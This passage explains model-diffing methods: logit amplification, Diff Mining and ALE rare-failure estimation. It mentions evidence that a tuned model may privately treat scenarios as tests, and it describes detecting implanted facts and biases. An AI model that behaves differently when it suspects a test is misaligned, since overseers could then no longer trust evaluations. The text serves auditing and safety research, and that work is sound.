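Anthropic takes the first result as a sign that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. The amplified logits show that tuning raised the probability of remarks that a scenario is a test. They are weaker evidence about any single answer, because amplification could also exaggerate a habit of describing unusual requests as tests.

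### Reading the difference and estimating rates

Amplification works poorly when the telltale tokens are extremely unlikely. If tuning raises a token's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million, α must be about 6 before the token has a 10% chance of appearing, and exaggerating every other difference sixfold may well turn the text into nonsense. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not generating text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages, lists the tokens whose logits tuning raised most at each position, and counts how often each token is listed.

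For a model tuned on invented facts about baking and programming, the list included the English and Chinese words for baking. Grouping tokens that rose together separated baking from programming and also produced a group of fragments in capital letters, a trace of the headings in the training documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than a method based on internal activations, even when the tuning data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. In models with implanted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

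Neither technique measures how often a behaviour occurs, and Goodfire warns that amplified rates are far too high. Sampling the tuned model directly is slow, since 2,000 answers without a failure are still compatible with a rate of about 1 in 670. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to calculate back from the amplified model. Their examples are models tuned to avoid a known failure, such as comparing two secret codes in a way that leaks information through its running time. They therefore push the logits in the opposite direction, from the tuned model back through the base model and beyond, until failures are common:

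log P_α = log P_before + α(log P_before − log P_after) + constant

Here α = −1 gives the tuned model and α = 0 the base model. Over part of this path, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line. A single batch of answers at a strength α* on that stretch provides both the failure rate there and the slope s of the line. The slope comes from the token probabilities of the failed answers, which show how quickly each would become more likely as α increased. The estimate for the tuned model is then

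rate(−1) = rate(α*) · exp(−(α* + 1) · s)

In the example with secret codes, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.7, for instance, the tuned model's failure rate would be about 1 in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. However, the straight line is not mathematically guaranteed. The method also works only for failures that a program can recognise, and it requires full access to both versions of the model.
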